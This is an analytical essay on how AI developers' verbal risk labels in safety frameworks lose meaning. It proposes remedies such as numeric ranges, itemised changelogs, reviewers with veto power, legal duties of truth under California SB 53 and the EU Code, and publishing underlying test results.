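The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also defines its terms. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, for example, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probability each term meant. The answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when people had the definitions in front of them.

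*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), a larger study, found the same problem in 25 samples of people across 24 countries and 17 languages. Laypeople interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they thought unlikely events were more likely than the panel meant. Their interpretations improved when the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term.

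So a glossary at the back of a safety framework would probably do little. The range would have to appear next to the word every time, including in the summary that journalists quote. These experiments didn't test risks as small as 1 in 10,000, which readers may find harder to picture than 10%.

Two phrases for the same probability can also give different impressions of the evidence. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" over positive ones such as "a small probability". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, which found that people took the negative terms as a sign of weaker scientific consensus. A developer that switches between "very unlikely" and "a very small chance" may therefore unintentionally change what readers believe about its evidence.

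There is much less evidence about how people read AI risk labels. The closest study seems to be *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a website that grades AI models from A+ to F−. Of 21 people who tried it, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent. The sample is tiny, the participants judged their own understanding, and letter grades aren't the same as "very low". A better study would repeat Kent's inquiry by asking the staff who chose "very low", and the people who read it, to write down a probability.

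#### Can anyone give an honest number?

One of the opponents Kent called "poets" accused him of giving language a bogus precision. That objection is stronger for AI than it was for a possible invasion of Yugoslavia. Analysts could look back at many earlier invasions, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to draw a base rate. Anthropic's staff have twice failed to agree on a likelihood.

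Kent advised analysts to call an event "possible", with no adjective, when it was important but they couldn't put odds on it. A developer could likewise write "not estimated" instead of "low", but would probably be reluctant to because "not estimated" is less reassuring. Kent's readers didn't like such answers either, and threatened to take their questions to people who knew less. He also warned that too many trivial "possibles" would dull readers' attention. Overusing "cannot rule out" could have the same effect.

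The objection is weaker against wide ranges or a stated limit on acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that such a limit gives outsiders a reference point, so they can see if it is later weakened. Outsiders would notice if a company raised its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but few would notice if it privately changed what it meant by "acceptable".

Numbers mainly protect against a change of meaning. They don't prevent compression, since a developer could place every model in the same well-defined range.

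### List every changed commitment

In his study of safety frameworks, Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. California and the European Union already regulate revisions, but neither requires this.

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). Developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

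| | SB 53 | EU Code | Zhu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A "material modification" of the framework | Any update | Each material change to a commitment |
| What the developer must write | A justification | A changelog of how and why the framework changed | A list of the changes and their direction |
| Who sees it | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days; the public gets a summary only where necessary | Anyone who wants to check the text |

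A developer could satisfy either existing rule with a sentence such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive", without naming the safeguards. The figures so far don't suggest that California's duty has helped. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in three revisions made before it took effect, and 67% in five made afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect.

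Itemised lists seem to help more than long explanations. Across the same eight revisions, the share of unidentified changes tended to fall as developers listed more items (a rank correlation of −0.58), and was less closely related to the length of the account (−0.24). Marked-up texts identify changes best. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its framework to 3.1, the marked-up text showed all five material changes, while the two written accounts published with it did not clearly identify two of them.

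Redlines have weaknesses too. They show every edit without marking which ones matter, and Anthropic's redline left the direction of two of the five changes unclear. They are also voluntary, so a company can skip them when they would be most useful. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Old versions also have to stay online. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside can check the changelog.

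A redline also cannot show when a company reinterprets a sentence without changing it, as Anthropic did with "significantly help" in April 2026. A complete list of changes would have to include these reinterpretations.

### Let outsiders reject a label

Outside reviewers can already criticise a label, but they usually can't overrule it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate. That verdict was more informative than the rating alone, but Anthropic didn't need METR's approval to publish the rating.

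The laws also mostly go no further than criticism. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outsiders took part in an assessment. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't include this requirement.

The EU *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* protects outsiders better. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

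A reviewer with a veto could refuse a "low" that the evidence doesn't support, and check a model against last year's definition as well as the new one. If the developer couldn't release a model without her approval, the label would also have consequences again.

A reviewer who hopes for another contract may come to share the developer's interests, much as brokers' analysts rated their firms' clients generously. It would be better if someone other than the developer chose and paid the reviewer.

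Reviewers should be able to reject labels that overstate a model's danger as well as labels that understate it. German employees challenge only grades that are too low. If AI reviewers likewise challenged only labels that were too mild, developers might label every uncertain model "High" to avoid a challenge, which would be safer but less informative.

### Punish false statements

SB 53 prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

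The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Since the law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of that developer's annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments reduced the limit from $10 million. The amendments also added an exception for statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

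An exception like this seems necessary because an honest estimate can turn out to be wrong. Without it, developers would have an even stronger reason to use phrases such as "cannot rule out", which are almost impossible to disprove. But the exception makes it important to know what a company believed when it chose a label. SB 53 therefore protects employees who assess these risks if they report a violation, though the amendments removed this protection for contractors.

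A legal duty to be truthful will be hard to enforce if companies use undefined words. Suppose a company's staff privately estimate a 3% chance of catastrophe and the company publishes "very low". If challenged, it could argue that 3% is very low. If it had defined "very low" as less than 1 in 1,000, an internal memo with the 3% estimate would be strong evidence against it. The duty works much better with numbers, but it also gives companies a reason not to publish any.

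German employers still give good grades despite a duty of truth, and SB 53 may likewise do more to make developers act on their labels than to keep those labels accurate. A large developer can face the same penalty for violating its own framework, so one that promises safeguards for "High" models has a legal reason to add them. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The developer can also loosen the promise first, since the law seems to allow it to change a threshold, release a model under the new rule and publish its justification afterwards, within 30 days.

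### Publish past labels and check them in hindsight

A developer could include a table in each system card showing how often it has used each label. US brokers have had to publish something similar since 2002, and their share of "buy" ratings fell for a while. Such a table would make it easy to see when labels have bunched into a narrow range. But a company could also start varying its labels for appearances, and a more even spread isn't necessarily more informative.

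Once a table shows that most models have reached the highest label, the developer needs to add a higher one. The EU Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI would have to add a tier above "Critical" before using its scale to meet this requirement for Astra's cyber capabilities.

#### Which predictions can anyone check?

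Checking whether old ratings were right is harder, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 for each reporting period, but it may actually be 1 in 100. The chance of 20 periods without a catastrophe is 98% at the developer's figure and 82% at the higher one. Twenty such periods would therefore favour the developer's figure by only about 1.2 to 1.

Smaller predictions are easier to test. Under the EU Code, a signatory must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Someone could check those forecasts a year or two later. In each model report, the company must also list foreseeable conditions under which its argument for acceptable risk would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs.

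Such a list is useful because the company writes it before knowing what will happen. ODNI similarly asks analysts to identify developments that would change their judgments and to explain, without boilerplate, how a new judgment differs from earlier ones. If the conditions it had stated for "low" changed, an AI developer that followed these rules would find it hard to keep using the word without giving a reason.

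Re-rating old models would help when criteria change. A developer that changes a threshold could also apply both the old and new definitions to its next model. The September system card, for example, could have included a sentence on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 would have crossed February's threshold for novel weapons. This takes little extra work when the same tests serve both definitions, but developers sometimes change a definition because the old tests have stopped working.

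The weakness is that the developer checks its own past work. Anthropic revised its February weapons rating, but a company that gains less from a reputation for candor might never look for such mistakes.

### Publish the results beneath the label

If two models are both rated "High", readers may still be able to tell from the test results which is more dangerous. Readers who have the scores can also detect some changes to the criteria by applying the old threshold themselves.

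Emmerson and colleagues' website, for example, combines 19 public tests and lets users trace each grade back to them. Users can also switch from a model's average performance to its worst response to each item across reworded requests and different settings. This lowers the 18 models' safety scores by 14 to 37 points, so readers who see only the average miss a good deal of bad behavior.

The researchers' grades for whole companies also range from B+ to F+. Outsiders who don't sell the models evidently find it easier to give low grades. But the grades depend on which tests the researchers chose, and public tests may cover the greatest dangers poorly.

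Detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker, so publishing everything would be reckless in some fields. SB 53 only requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and results when they release a model. Developers can remove sensitive material, but they must normally describe the kind of information removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. They send summaries of risks from models used inside the company to a state agency confidentially.

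Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, a company can't choose its five most reassuring examples. Signatories publish a summary for the public only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

A confidential report could be more candid than a public one, since customers and investors won't read it. It could also leave the public with a label that has little evidence behind it. The AI Office can compare the two versions, and it would help the public by saying when they give different impressions.

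Even full results lose value when tests become too easy, because the scores vary as little as the labels do. The developer then needs harder tests.

### Which remedy addresses which loss?

| Remedy | Change of meaning | Compression | Moved criterion | Loss of consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers beside the words | Strong protection | No protection | Makes a rewrite easier to notice | No protection |
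| A list of every changed commitment | Some protection | No protection | Strong, if old versions stay online | Shows when a promised safeguard disappears |
| Reviewers who can reject a label | Some protection | Strong, if they can reject labels in both directions | Some, if they also apply the old definition | Strong, if release depends on their approval |
| A legal duty of truth | Weak without definitions | Weak | Weak | Some, if the law also enforces promised safeguards |
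| Past labels and re-ratings | Some protection | Makes it visible | Strong, if the old tests still work | Little protection |
| Test results | Some protection | Strong, until the tests become too easy | Strong, if the tests stay the same | No protection |

A developer could start printing a number beside each label and publishing a redline now, with little effort. Independent reviewers with a veto would probably achieve more, but a company is unlikely to give outsiders that power unless a law requires it.

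### What warning signs could an outsider track?

Someone with access only to public documents could check the following signs every few months.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | What the record showed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all releases or threats get the same label | Compression | Anthropic's June and September system cards together rated all four main threats "low" |
| The qualifiers change but the main word doesn't | Compression | Novel weapons stayed "low" from February to June, though Anthropic thought the risk had risen |
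| A developer rewrites a threshold as a model approaches it | Moved criterion | Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before releasing Mythos 5 |
| Changelogs omit or blur material changes | Moved criterion | 30% or 64% of changes in Zhu's sample, depending on the standard |
| A serious label brings no new safeguards | Loss of consequence | Not yet in cybersecurity, where "Critical" led OpenAI to add protections |
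| Writers and readers attach different odds to a word | Change of meaning | Unclear without a survey of both groups |

The share of releases with the same label is the easiest of these to calculate, but it is also easy to misread. If an honest developer would call 70% of its models "High", five "High" labels in a row would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and ten in a row about 3%. A run of identical labels is more worrying if the underlying test results vary widely, because the developer then isn't using its labels to report those differences.
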